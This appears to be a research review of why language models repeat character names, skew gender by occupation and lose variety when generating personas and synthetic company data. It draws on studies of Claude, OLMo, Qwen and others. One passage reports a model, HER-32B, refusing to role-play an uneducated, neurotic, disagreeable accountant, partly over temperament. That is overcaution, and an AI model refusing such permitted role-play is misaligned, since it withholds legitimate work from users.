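| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Opus 4.5 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Opus 4.6 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

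The paper gives Sonnet 4's peak rate as 66% in one table, 67% in another and 73% in the text. The first two are both 20 out of 30, rounded differently. The 73% would be 22 out of 30, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty from using only 30 prompts. For 20 out of 30, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 84%.

The fall from 20 to 2 between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.6 is far too large to be chance, but the decline wasn't steady. Elena Vasquez became more common again in Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Brzozowski and Chung take the overall decline as evidence that Anthropic actively suppressed the names, but this is conjecture, since new training data could have had the same effect. An earlier default, Elena Rodriguez, disappeared during 2025 while Elena Vasquez remained common.

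The paper also reports that the two names appear together far more often than chance would predict. The evidence is weakest in Sonnet 4, the version with the most pairs. If the names were unrelated, about 5 of its responses would contain both (18 × 9 ÷ 30), and 7 did. Across all nine versions, the expected total is about 13 and the actual total is 26, so the names do seem to be linked.

Other companies' models have different default names. Gemini 2.5 Flash used the name Aris Thorne in 93% of responses about one expert, and paired it with Lena Petrova in 37% of responses about two experts. OpenAI's models most often used Elara Voss, in up to 23% of responses, and did not regularly pair it with another name. Shared web text alone would not produce such different defaults, so something specific to each company's data or training must contribute.

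### Names for particular jobs

These prompts mostly concern fictional scientists rather than office staff. A few are closer to staff listings, such as requests for a research lab's "about us" page or a department's faculty list, but the paper doesn't report their results separately. Brzozowski and Chung also found the names on real websites, including a former volcano site whose "Meet Our Team" page introduces both Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen as experts. Because the researchers searched for those names, such pages show that the names appear in published staff lists, but not how often.

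The closest evidence on jobs comes from *AI Names*, a blog post in which Voss reports asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the name of a character in a novel, 100 times per role. The software developer was named Marcus Chen all 100 times. The plumbers had 46 different names, but all were men's, and nearly half of the plumbers were called Frank.

Brzozowski and Chung found no Marcus Chen in their 30 single-expert responses from the same version of Claude. A model can therefore rarely use a name for scientists yet give it to every developer, so the name's decline in one role is little evidence of a decline in another. Repeated names can also skew demographics, because a model that starts every developer's profile with the name Marcus will make nearly every developer a man.

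Neither study generated a whole company's staff list and counted the names. A model that writes the list in a single response has the earlier names in its context, so it would probably avoid reusing them. Names would then repeat between companies, for example with a Marcus Chen in each engineering department.

### What happens when common names are banned

Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, tested whether instructions can remove the repetition. They collected 44,782 stories in four languages from 20 models and calculated the probability that two randomly chosen characters have the same name. If name $i$ appears $c_i$ times among $N$ characters, the probability is

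$$SR = \frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

If 20 of 100 characters are called Elara and the rest all have different names, the chance that two characters picked at random share a name is (20 × 19) ÷ (100 × 99), or 3.8%. The researchers divided the overall chance of a match between names that were already common in a model's ordinary stories and names that were not.

| Method | From names already common | From other names | Total |
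|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 7.0% | 0.3% | 7.3% |
| Ban on the model's 20 commonest names | 0.2% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Choice among several sets of names, with overused names rejected | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The ban led models to repeat other names. Google's Gemma 3 used Hemlock 44 times, and a version of Gemma trained to avoid overused phrases used Fitzwilliam 51 times. Mozo Quesada and colleagues write that the new names are as heavily concentrated as the old ones, but by their own averages, total repetition fell by more than three quarters. The ban also made the names less realistic. The share of characters whose first name appears in official name records fell from 52% to 20% in English stories and from 43% to 9% in German stories. For an invented company, unrealistic names could be a worse problem than a few repeated common ones.

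In the four model families that could answer with or without reasoning first, reasoning increased repetition by 0.1 to 2.6 percentage points. A general instruction to avoid clichéd names had no reliable effect.

The most successful method had the model write a story with placeholders and then propose five sets of names with probabilities, a form of verbalized sampling. This cut repetition by 89% even before the program began to penalise overused names. The models could evidently still produce many other names, so training had made a few names the default answer to an ordinary request without erasing the rest.

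### Rare in the training data, common in the stories

If models copied the frequencies in their training text, their favourite names would be common in that text. Hamilton and Mimno (2026) tested this in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*. They collected 20,000 stories from four models, using prompts such as "Write a story", and found that 88.3% of the stories contained at least one of 11 words. They then looked for those words in published novels and in OLMo 3's training data. The table gives uses per million words.

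| Word | Generated stories | Published novels | Pre-training fiction | Fiction in tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

Both names are much more common in the tuning data than in novels or web fiction, but still 11 to 46 times rarer than in the generated stories. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in the tuning data contain any of the 11 words. The share of stories with at least one of them rises from 3.0% in the data for supervised fine-tuning to 8.0% for preference tuning and 10.9% for reinforcement learning. The comparison between generated stories and tuning data isn't exact, because the stories come from four models and the tuning data from only one.

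In theory, preference tuning can turn a rare answer into the usual one. It typically aims to raise a score $r$ for each answer $y$ while keeping the model close to its starting point. The ideal result is

$$P(y) \propto P_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $P_0$ is the probability before tuning and a smaller $\beta$ allows larger changes. Suppose a model calls 1% of its heroes Elias, and stories about Elias score 0.5 higher than the rest. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of Elias increase by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148, and the share rises from 1% to 60%.

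Nobody has shown that this happened to Elias. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that tuning steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which are common in the tuning data, and towards safe stories about lighthouse keepers. They leave testing this to later work. A direct test would be to remove the 3,053 stories, tune the model again and check whether Elias disappears.

### The stage at which variety is lost

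Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much the answers from a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 differed in meaning after each stage of tuning. They collected 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks, from summaries to stories. The table shows changes in variety as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version of OLMo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
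|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | | | | 93% |

Some of this loss of variety is desirable, since a model that gives fewer wrong answers to a maths problem will also give fewer different answers. That can't explain the loss in creative writing, where 16 stories from the base model were as varied as 6.9 completely different stories, and 16 from the tuned models were as varied as 2.6.

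Both full versions went through the same three kinds of tuning but lost variety at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the tuning examples, which came from just two other models for Think and from more sources for Instruct. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the examples, because Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model. When the researchers stopped Think from reasoning, its answers became less accurate but no more varied on almost every task. They conclude that changes at the time of use cannot restore variety on their own. Their test doesn't support so broad a conclusion, and the name study did restore variety, at least in names, by changing the request.

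Two studies of gender and jobs suggest that preference tuning pushes models towards a single answer. In one, *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023), a lightly tuned model could match the share of women in each occupation when told to. With more tuning on human preferences, models tended to put all the probability on either "he" or "she" for a given job. This modal generation doesn't consistently favour either sex.

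*Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests ways to train models to reproduce the real proportions of men and women in each occupation. Direct preference optimization (DPO) failed badly because it pushes a model towards one best response. Training directly on the target proportions worked, so tuning doesn't have to make a model generate the same typical worker every time for a given job.

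### How the assumed share of women changes

Loss of variety doesn't explain why a model chooses women for some jobs and men for others. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) examines that choice at four stages of one OLMo 3 model's training: the base model, after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO, and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

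Each prompt gave a worker's occupation, one of 15, and whether the person had attended university, and asked for a story of up to 300 words. In half of the experiment, the prompt left out the person's gender. The researchers requested 20 stories for each combination of profile, training stage and temperature (four settings), 9,600 in all. Another model then labelled the worker in each story male, female or unstated. In a check on stories where the prompt had given the gender, 90.5% of its labels were right.

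Compared with the base model, the odds that a worker was a woman were 2.31 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after DPO and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. The table converts these odds ratios into shares of women for four illustrative starting points.

| Women, base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 13% | 14% |
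| 20% | 37% | 41% | 44% |
| 50% | 70% | 73% | 76% |
| 80% | 90% | 92% | 93% |

The base model already produced a higher share of women than US labour statistics show for 2025 in nearly all of the 84 occupations that Gadhia and colleagues considered. In the 15 they studied in full, the tuned models exceeded the official share in all but the most male-dominated jobs, and the gap grew at every stage of tuning.

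The jobs kept their stereotypical order. Across all four stages, the odds of generating a woman were 7.4 times as high for nurses as for artists, and 0.006 times as high for carpenters as for artists. The statistical model assumes that tuning multiplies these odds by the same factor in every job, so it can measure a uniform shift towards women but not whether tuning also exaggerates the differences between jobs.

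The change from the base model to supervised fine-tuning is the largest but also the hardest to interpret. Some of it could come from the prompts, since the tuned models received an instruction while the base model received a first-person text to continue, ending in words such as "The carpenter is". The later stages used identical prompts, but their confidence intervals overlap heavily (1.72 to 3.11 after supervised fine-tuning, 2.14 to 4.62 after reinforcement learning), so the evidence for a further rise is weak.

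The fine-tuning data offers no obvious explanation for the skew. Words for women are only 7.7% more common in it than words for men, and most mentions of the 15 occupations refer to men. But Gadhia and colleagues examined only the Instruct data. If the model was first trained on the Think examples, as Karouzos and colleagues describe, much of its fine-tuning data remains unchecked.

In the other half of the experiment, the prompt stated the worker's gender. The base model's stories about women were slightly more varied than those about men. Tuning increased the variety of the stories about men by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations but had little lasting effect on those about women, so the stories about women ended up more uniform. The increase for men also conflicts with the large losses of variety that Karouzos and colleagues found in the same family of models. The two teams used different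 tasks, prompts and temperatures, so tuning may not reduce variety in every kind of text.

### Does safety tuning overcorrect?

A popular explanation for the surplus of women is that developers tune models to counter old stereotypes and overshoot. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest this for the occupations where models reversed a male majority, but didn't test it. Chen, Zhan and colleagues make the argument in more detail in *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025). They asked ten models to write the opening of a story about a person in each of 106 occupations, 75 times per occupation. Women were at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, and men were in only five.

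The study's only test of the cause compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with GPT-2 XL, an older model without this kind of tuning. GPT-2 XL made 82% of its characters men. The two models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of tuning.

The OLMo studies provide a better test because they compare stages of the same model. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) examined 220 occupations in the first OLMo. The model's pre-training text linked only 28 of them more often with women than with men, and the base model also produced too few women. Supervised fine-tuning brought the share of women closer to the real one, and preference tuning pushed it above the real share in most occupations. The overcorrection theory predicts this pattern, although the base model again received different prompts than the tuned versions.

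OLMo 3 fits the theory less well, because its base model generated too many female personas before any tuning. Newer pre-training text may contain more writing by tuned models, and base models would learn the same patterns from it, but neither team tested that.

Even where tuning does add women, safety training may not be the cause. Thaler and colleagues found that the preferred answers in the first OLMo's general preference data were less dominated by men than the rejected ones (an average imbalance of 12.8% compared with 20.4%). Training on those preferences could add women even if nobody intended it. A proper test would tune the same base model twice, once with the safety examples and once without, but none of these studies did so.

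### Which causes have experimental support

Sampling is not the main cause. The name Elena Vasquez appeared in two thirds of Sonnet 4's responses even at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Temperature can still change the size of a skew. In the study by Gadhia and colleagues, raising it from 0.2 to 1.0 would cut the odds of a woman by roughly 60%, an effect about as large as that of supervised fine-tuning. Thaler and colleagues found that sampling settings made little practical difference, but the lowest temperature they tried was 0.7.

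| Explanation | Support |
|---|---|
| Tuning reduces the variety of answers | Experiments on OLMo 3 across 15 tasks, with a conflicting result for stories about workers |
| Preference tuning favours one gender per job | Experiments on pronouns and on matching real proportions |
| Tuning raises the share of women | Experiments on two generations of OLMo, with different prompts for base and tuned models |
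| Models copy gender patterns from pre-training text | Strong correlation in the first OLMo, but no experiment that changed the text |
| A few tuning examples create the favourite names | The names are more common in tuning data; nobody has removed them and retrained |
| Safety tuning overcorrects for gender | Conjecture |
| Anthropic deliberately suppressed repeated names | Conjecture |

The stage-by-stage studies cover gender and variety, but not race. Van der Linden and colleagues argue that similar racial errors in models from different companies suggest common training data, but they had no access to that data. The near absence of Black workers is one of the most consistent errors in generated workforces, and its cause is still unknown. Tuning for diversity probably isn't the cause, since it should have made Black workers more common.

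## Whether more detail, larger samples or stronger models restore variety

Most people who need a generated workforce can't retrain the model, but they can give each persona more detail, generate more personas, switch to a better model or ask for a whole distribution at once. Researchers have tested all four remedies, mostly by measuring how personas answer questions. Few have measured job profiles, so the results apply most directly to simulated surveys and to companies such as OfficeTown's, where models play the employees.

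### Letting the model write more of each person

A persona with only an age, sex, race and home state seems too thin to have opinions, so an obvious remedy is to have a model add more detail. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues tested this by comparing four levels of detail across about a million American personas. They drew the basic facts for 1,000 people per state from census tables that report all four attributes together.

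| Level | Content | Who chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Age, sex, race, state | Census tables |
| Objective | Adds income, education, occupation and similar facts | Model, mostly from fixed lists |
| Subjective | Adds personality, lifestyle, religion, ideology and party | Model, partly in its own words |
| Descriptive | A free biography built on the basic facts | Model |

Six open models wrote the personas, and each model also answered for the personas the others wrote. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and voted as them in the 2024 presidential election, the personas with only census facts came closest to the real result. As the model wrote more of each persona, the vote moved further towards the Democrats, until Kamala Harris won every state, though Donald Trump actually won 31. The simulations of 2016 and 2020 also shifted towards the Democrats, even though those results were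 presumably in the training text.

The drift also appeared outside elections. With more model-written content, personas increasingly preferred a cleaner but more expensive car, a liberal arts degree over a scientific one, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. There are no real answers to compare with these preferences, so they show only the direction of the change. On 500 questions from Pew surveys, the effect of detail depended on the topic.

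Li and colleagues attribute the drift to the tone of the biographies, which became more positive and emotional as the models wrote more. Words such as "proud", "family" and "community" were common, and hardship was almost absent. Cheerful, emotional people might well give more progressive answers on social issues, but nobody tested this by rewriting the biographies in a neutral tone. The drift may also have a simpler cause, because the subjective template asks the model for each persona's party, and picking too many Democrats would skew the election result. One model, Yi-34B, leaned to the right instead.

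### Invented detail and real detail

One short sentence can provide most of the benefit of a persona. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) had seven models answer 100 open-ended questions from real users, on subjects such as religion and economic systems. The models answered both without a persona and as 20 different people, described at four levels of detail. Yao measured how much the opinions differed in meaning.

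Yao found that, for most models, naming an occupation ("You are an elementary school teacher") gave most of the gain in variety. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location didn't reliably help, and it made the opinions of three models less varied. Education, income, religion and politics added almost nothing, and a 150-word life story restored a little variety. Even with the life story, opinions were only 13.6% further apart than with no persona. Employee personas nearly always have an occupation, so they already contain the most useful detail. Yao did not compare the opinions with those of real people.

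Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, found a larger effect inside the models. They recorded the numbers a model computes while answering as each persona and used them to measure the distance between personas. In a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, the average distance fell from 14.4 for personas with only an age and gender to 5.9 for the most detailed ones, a drop of 59%. The drop in the base version was about 35%, which fits the evidence that tuning reduces variety. Personas from NVIDIA's Nemotron collection were also close together, averaging 5.25.

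Personas can be close together inside a model and still give different answers, so the team's prediction test is more informative. The models predicted whether a company's social media posts would get high or low engagement. They were right 61.8% of the time when given personas with only an age and gender, and 52.7% of the time when given detailed customer profiles written by a model. But the detailed profiles described each brand's ideal customers, while the simple ones described a broader public, so the two sets differed in who the people were as well as in how much detail they gave.

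The source of the detail may matter more than the amount. Özkan (2026), in *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, built personas from 2,414 Turkish respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. Özkan scored the match between simulated and real answers as 100 × (1 − total variation distance). Adding five of a person's real values to their demographics raised the score for ten other attitudes by 2.9 points with one model and 3.6 with another. Adding a backstory lowered the score by 10 to 11 points and made the answers much more alike.

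Lee and colleagues also conclude that personas help when they include evidence about real behaviour, not because they make the prompt longer. Even well-chosen attributes have uneven effects. The gains from Ye and colleagues' research-based attributes also differed between GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

### Generating more personas

A larger sample doesn't correct a model's defaults, because each additional persona comes from the same process. The evolved programs in *Persona Generators* instead choose a well-spaced set of personas in advance.

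*The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can keep a large population varied when every persona starts out different. The researchers wrote 1,144 profiles with 26 attributes each, including age, occupation, hobbies and personality traits. As each persona, the models took a 44-question personality test, judged 131 moral dilemmas and introduced themselves three times. The researchers had answers from 2,058 real people to compare with the personality test results. They treated each person's or persona's answers as a point in a space with 44 dimensions, one per question, and used three measures to describe how the points fill that space.

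Coverage is the share of real people who have at least one persona no further away than their fifth-nearest real neighbour.

Uniformity describes whether the personas are spread out or bunched together. It is measured with the Hopkins statistic, which compares the distance from random points to the nearest persona with the distance from personas to their nearest neighbours. The score is about 0.5 when these distances are similar and approaches 1 when the personas form tight clusters, because random points then usually fall in the gaps.

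Complexity is the number of independent ways in which neighbouring personas differ. If $r_i$ is the distance from persona $x$ to its $i$-th nearest neighbour, and the calculation uses $k$ neighbours, then

$$\text{LID}_k(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

If the four nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, as they might be along a line, the complexity is 1.7. If they are at 3.2, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, it is 10.5. In a space with many dimensions, most neighbours are about equally far away because they can differ in so many directions.

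High coverage doesn't guarantee variety. In an example from the paper, personas along a thin line through the space score 0.89 on coverage even though they differ in only one way. This can happen because people's answers to 44 questions are usually far apart, so each person's neighbourhood is large and a single line can pass through many neighbourhoods.

The revised paper covers eight models. The figures below come from the first version, which also included Claude Haiku 4.5 and MiniMax-M2.

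| | Coverage | Uniformity | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.44 | 0.68 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 |

No model scored well on both coverage and complexity. Qwen3-4B covered most kinds of people, but its personas differed from one another in about half as many ways. MiniMax-M2-Her, a model tuned for role-play, produced a complex and evenly spread population that hardly overlapped with real people. A model can also pass on one task and fail on another. CoSER-Llama-8B gave the middle answer to 84% of the personality questions but used the answer scale for the moral dilemmas more fully than any other model.

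Increasing the population from 50 personas to 1,100 did not restore variety. This is compatible with Yao's recommendation to use more personas rather than more detailed ones. Going from 5 personas to 20 adds opinions that the first five happened not to mention, but a sample of hundreds already contains most of what the model tends to produce. When Yao divided 20 personas into four groups of five, 59% to 82% of the kinds of opinion in each group were missing from the others. Some of this difference is chance, because two random halves of the same set of responses also differ by about 30%.

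### What disappears from self-introductions

When the personas introduced themselves, they rarely mentioned some of their assigned attributes. On average across the eight models, 89% of introductions mentioned the persona's gender and 86% the country, but only 57% mentioned politics, 30% age and 23% social class. Someone who judged a generated workforce by its biographies would therefore see a variety of countries but little sign of class differences.

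These rates come from keyword searches, so some are unreliable. The list for men includes "he" followed by a space, which a plain text search would also find in "the", so the 89% for gender is probably too high. The low figures for age and class are more convincing because their lists include common words, such as "school" and "modest", that should inflate the counts. Real people may not mention their class when they introduce themselves either, and Xiao and colleagues had no human introductions for comparison.

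One model, HER-32B, refused to play an accountant with no education, high neuroticism and low agreeableness, partly on the grounds that such a temperament might not suit a stable accounting career. The lack of education is a reasonable ground for refusal, but neurotic and disagreeable accountants exist, and a model that refuses to play them would leave them out of an invented company.

### Larger and newer models

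Larger models didn't produce more varied populations in this study. The two larger Qwen3 models had lower coverage and complexity than the smallest one. Qwen3-32B didn't use a wider range of the answer scale when allowed to reason before answering.

Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfectly Imperfect*, tested newer models on a different kind of variety, the mistakes people make. Each persona's profile included demographics, personality traits and a level of cognitive reflection, the tendency to question a first intuition. The personas took the same tests as 473 adults. One question was how many cubic feet of dirt are in a hole three feet deep, wide and long. The correct answer is zero because a hole contains no dirt, but many people answer 27.

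The personas reproduced the spread of people's personality scores fairly well on questionnaires. On the two reflection tests, every Claude Sonnet 4.6 persona got full marks, even those whose profiles gave them the lowest level of reflection. With Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 49% to 85% of personas got full marks, compared with fewer than 10% of people.

Sonnet 5 came closest to human performance. On an established reflection test, it gave the tempting wrong answer about a third of the time, as people do. On a new test that the team helped to develop, it did so 26% of the time, compared with 41% for people. Despite these averages, the personas' scores were split unrealistically. Most personas without full marks got none or one of the four questions right, while most people scored in between on the new test.

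This is some evidence that newer models can do better, but Sonnet 5 could reason before answering and Sonnet 4.6 could not. The researchers also chose the other three models because they had made such mistakes in preliminary trials, so newer models in general may do worse. None of the studies in this section tests the strongest models of late 2026. The newer models that Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested were no better at combining two traits, so there is little reason to assume the next model will fix the problem.

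### How faithful personas can make an unrealistic population

Xiao and colleagues also found that the models that followed each profile most closely exaggerated the differences between people the most. They measured how closely a model followed each profile with a rank correlation, which is high when personas with more of a trait in their profile also score higher on it in the test. They measured the differences with Cohen's $d$, which is the gap between the average scores of personas with high and low levels of a trait, divided by the typical spread within a group.

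| Model | Fidelity per persona | Gap between high and low |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.41 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.92 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.94 | 13.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.95 | 13.7 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 0.95 | 15.7 |

This is possible because a rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose real extraverts average 3.8 on a five-point scale and introverts 2.8, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group. The averages are 2 standard deviations apart, and some introverts score higher than some extraverts. If a model gives extraverts about 4.8 and introverts about 1.2, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the averages are 12 standard deviations apart. All of its extraverts then score higher than all of its introverts, so its fidelity is higher, but nobody in its population is moderately outgoing.

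The researchers compare these gaps with a threshold of 2, which is considered very large in personality research. That threshold is too strict for groups defined by the trait itself, because the top and bottom thirds of a population differ by about 4 if real scores follow a bell curve. Qwen3-4B's gap is ordinary by that standard, but the most faithful models' gaps are still two to four times too large.

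The paper first called these populations the most stereotyped, but the revised version calls them the most polarised. The new wording fits the evidence better, because the exaggerated differences are in personality traits stated in the profiles. Politics, gender, country and class together explained at most about 2% of the variation in answers to the moral dilemmas.

The same conflict appears when researchers match personas to real individuals. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès built 14,000 personas from the profiles of real respondents in 28 European countries and compared their answers to 15 attitude questions. People's answers vary for two reasons: people with different profiles tend to think differently, and people with the same profile also disagree. If $Y$ is an answer and $X$ a profile, the total variance is

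$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}\big(E[Y\mid X]\big) + E\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid X)\big]$$

The best guess about one person's answer is the average answer of everyone with the same profile. A model that always made this guess would have the smallest possible error for individuals, but it would remove all disagreement among people with the same profile, making the second term zero.

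The table shows both parts, scaled so that the total for real people is 1. The first row and its share of each model's total variance come from the published results. The other two rows are approximations calculated from those figures.

| Source of variation | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between profiles | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Within a profile | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
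| Total | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.64 |

Gemini's total variation is nearly right, so checking only overall variety might not reveal a problem. But it exaggerates the differences between profiles about threefold and loses two thirds of the variation within them. Running the same prompt again adds little variety, because the differences between runs amount to only 12% of the variation among people that profiles don't explain.

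The models' answers were closer to the typical answer for a profile than real people's answers were (a correlation of 0.59 for Gemini and 0.44 for people). But the models' answers correlated only weakly with those of the actual person (0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini). Suchecki and Florès warn that more detail may make personas more predictable without making them more like individuals. In an invented company, two administrators of the same age and background would then agree far more often than real colleagues do.

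### Asking for the distribution first

Özkan tries to avoid this conflict by separating the two tasks. The model first estimates how the whole population would divide, using verbalized sampling, and a program then gives each persona an answer that fits both the overall split and the persona's profile. The chance that persona $i$ gives answer $a$ is

$$P_i(a) \propto w_i(a)\,p(a)$$

where $p(a)$ is the estimated share of the population and $w_i(a)$ reflects how well the answer suits the profile. Suppose the model estimates that 60% of a company's staff prefer the office and 40% prefer home. If an employee's profile makes home twice as suitable, the weights are 0.6 × 1 and 0.4 × 2, so the chance of choosing home is 0.8 ÷ 1.4, or 57%. The model makes its estimate once per question, however many employees there are.

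Özkan compared this estimate with the answers of 40 personas, each responding separately, in four scenarios with five runs each.

| | Direct estimate | Separate personas |
|---|---|---|
| Share giving the most common answer | 36% | 69% |
| Entropy, in bits | 2.1 | 1.1 |

The total variation distance between the separate personas' answers and the direct estimate was 0.44. The personas converged most when one answer seemed clearly sensible, but they also converged on matters of taste, such as food. This comparison doesn't show that the direct estimate is realistic, because both come from the same model.

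The test against the Turkish survey is better evidence. Asking for a distribution improved the match with real answers by about 7 to 10 points in three model families. But it overcorrected, raising the standard deviation of the answers from roughly half the real figure to between 1.26 and 1.37 times the real figure. A further adjustment brought this down to 1.11 times and improved the match by another 2.1 points. Changing the temperature between 0.3 and 1.3 had no effect, because a higher temperature makes each persona's answers more random without making the personas differ from one another.

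Direct estimation works less well where the model can't already know the answer. For a past Turkish election, the direct estimate was only 0.051 from the official result, but the model was probably recalling that result, which was well known before its training ended. Separate personas gave the largest party 88% of the vote, when it received 42.6%. In another test, Özkan changed details in the prompt and measured how far the average opinion moved on a ten-point scale. A relevant change moved it by 1.13 points, and an irrelevant one by 1.49. The model's estimates for particular groups are therefore hard to trust, and an invented company has no published survey results for the model to recall.

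Realistic survey answers also don't guarantee realistic behaviour. When 60 personas built from the Turkish survey booked flights, 80% took the cheapest option. High earners paid for comfort more often than middle earners (32% compared with 7%), but most of them still took the cheapest flight.

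## Whether invented companies resemble real ones

Builders of synthetic test data often describe it as realistic, but outsiders can rarely check. *The challenge of generating and evolving real-life like synthetic test data* (2026), a systematic review of 37 studies, counted 24 whose data resembled real data. The reviewers based this count on the studies' own descriptions because they could not evaluate the data themselves. In the other 13, it was unclear whether the data was realistic or whether the researchers had produced any.

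### Era's realism scorecard

Gruenbaum and colleagues, who built Era by Eon, did try to measure realism. Their invented companies have no real counterparts, so they could not calculate a distance from a real dataset. Instead, they wrote a scorecard of 28 checks that compare each company with reference values, acceptable ranges or consistency rules. The checks fall into five groups, or axes, each scored from 0 to 100.

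The test of the improvements to the generator used 23 company specifications. Each company was generated twice from the same seed, once with the original settings and once with the revised ones.

| Axis | Example of a check | Original | Revised | Companies scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual fields | Does the mix of ticket priorities match the reference? | 63.6 | 97.7 | 5 |
| Relationships between fields | Do larger customers tend to have larger deals? | 54.9 | 97.1 | 5 original, 7 revised |
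| Time | What share of events falls in local business hours? | 83.2 | 99.7 | 23 |
| Distribution across customers | What share of tickets comes from the busiest 10%? | 36.6 | 93.9 | 4 |
| Text | Do a ticket's subject, description and comments concern the same issue? | 34.3 | 98.6 | 23 |
| Overall | | 60.3 | 99.1 | 23 |

The lowest score for any company rose from 41.1 to 94.9. The builders also score every change on a seed they never used in development, to guard against tuning the generator to particular seeds. The lowest score on that seed is 91.

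Three of the axes cover few companies because the program skips any check that has too little data. Small companies give erratic results. In one with 12 customers, the same correlation was 0.55 with one seed and −0.26 with another. The last column implies that between 7 and 16 of the revised companies received scores for time and text alone. The average of those two revised scores is 99.15, almost the same as the overall 99.1, so the overall score mainly reflects when events happen and how varied and coherent the text is.

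*The Era by Eon Benchmark*, the companion paper, gives different figures for 23 companies. The mean score rose from 61.8 to 97.0 after five rounds of revision and later reached 98.6, and the lowest score rose from 48.6 to 92.8. The differences between the papers are small compared with the improvement. Further revisions could explain the higher final scores but not the different starting scores, because the same scorecard should always give the original companies the same scores. Either the scorecard changed between the papers or the setting that recreates the original generator doesn't reproduce it exactly.

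### What a score of 99.1 means

The generator and the scorecard use the same table of 13 reference targets. Suppose 20% of support tickets in real companies are urgent, but the table says 8%. Era would make 8% of its tickets urgent and receive full marks, while a real company would lose points. Gruenbaum and colleagues acknowledge that the scorecard cannot reveal an incorrect target.

The three estimated targets cover where sales leads come from, how positive sales calls are and how long the calls last. For most of the other targets, the published table gives the origin only as "industry" or "structural", so readers can't look up the figures behind them. Neither the targets nor the checks that Gruenbaum and colleagues describe cover the company's own staff, so a company whose employees were all 30-year-old men would lose no points.

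The builders also report no score for a real company, so nobody knows whether a real company would score 99 or 70. Some targets come from Eon's own operational data, so Eon may have records it could use to run this test. All the researchers work for Eon, which runs the generator as a hosted service and benefits from a high score. A test by an outside team with access to real records would provide much stronger evidence.

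The scores show that the generator follows its specification far more closely than before. Both versions of each company had the same industry, size and seed, so the revisions must have caused the improvement. This is useful for a developer who needs uneven customer activity and events in a plausible order. However, the scores are a quality-control check and provide little evidence of how closely the companies resemble real ones.

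### Searching for traces of the generator

A second program, which the builders call an adversarial detector, looks for signs that records are artificial, such as customers named Dunn, Dunn2 and Dunn3, evenly spaced timestamps, and customers who all have the same number of contacts. It found 137 such patterns in the original companies, affecting 55.2% of records, and none in the revised ones. The most common were identical counts (40 cases) and evenly spaced timestamps (33).

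The detector can catch flaws that the scorecard misses, such as numbered names, which would reveal that a company is invented without changing its deals or tickets. But it finds only the patterns on its list, and the builders removed those patterns from the generator, so a result of zero is unsurprising. They also have not calibrated it on a large collection of real business records, some of which might trigger it, for example when an automatic job runs every hour.

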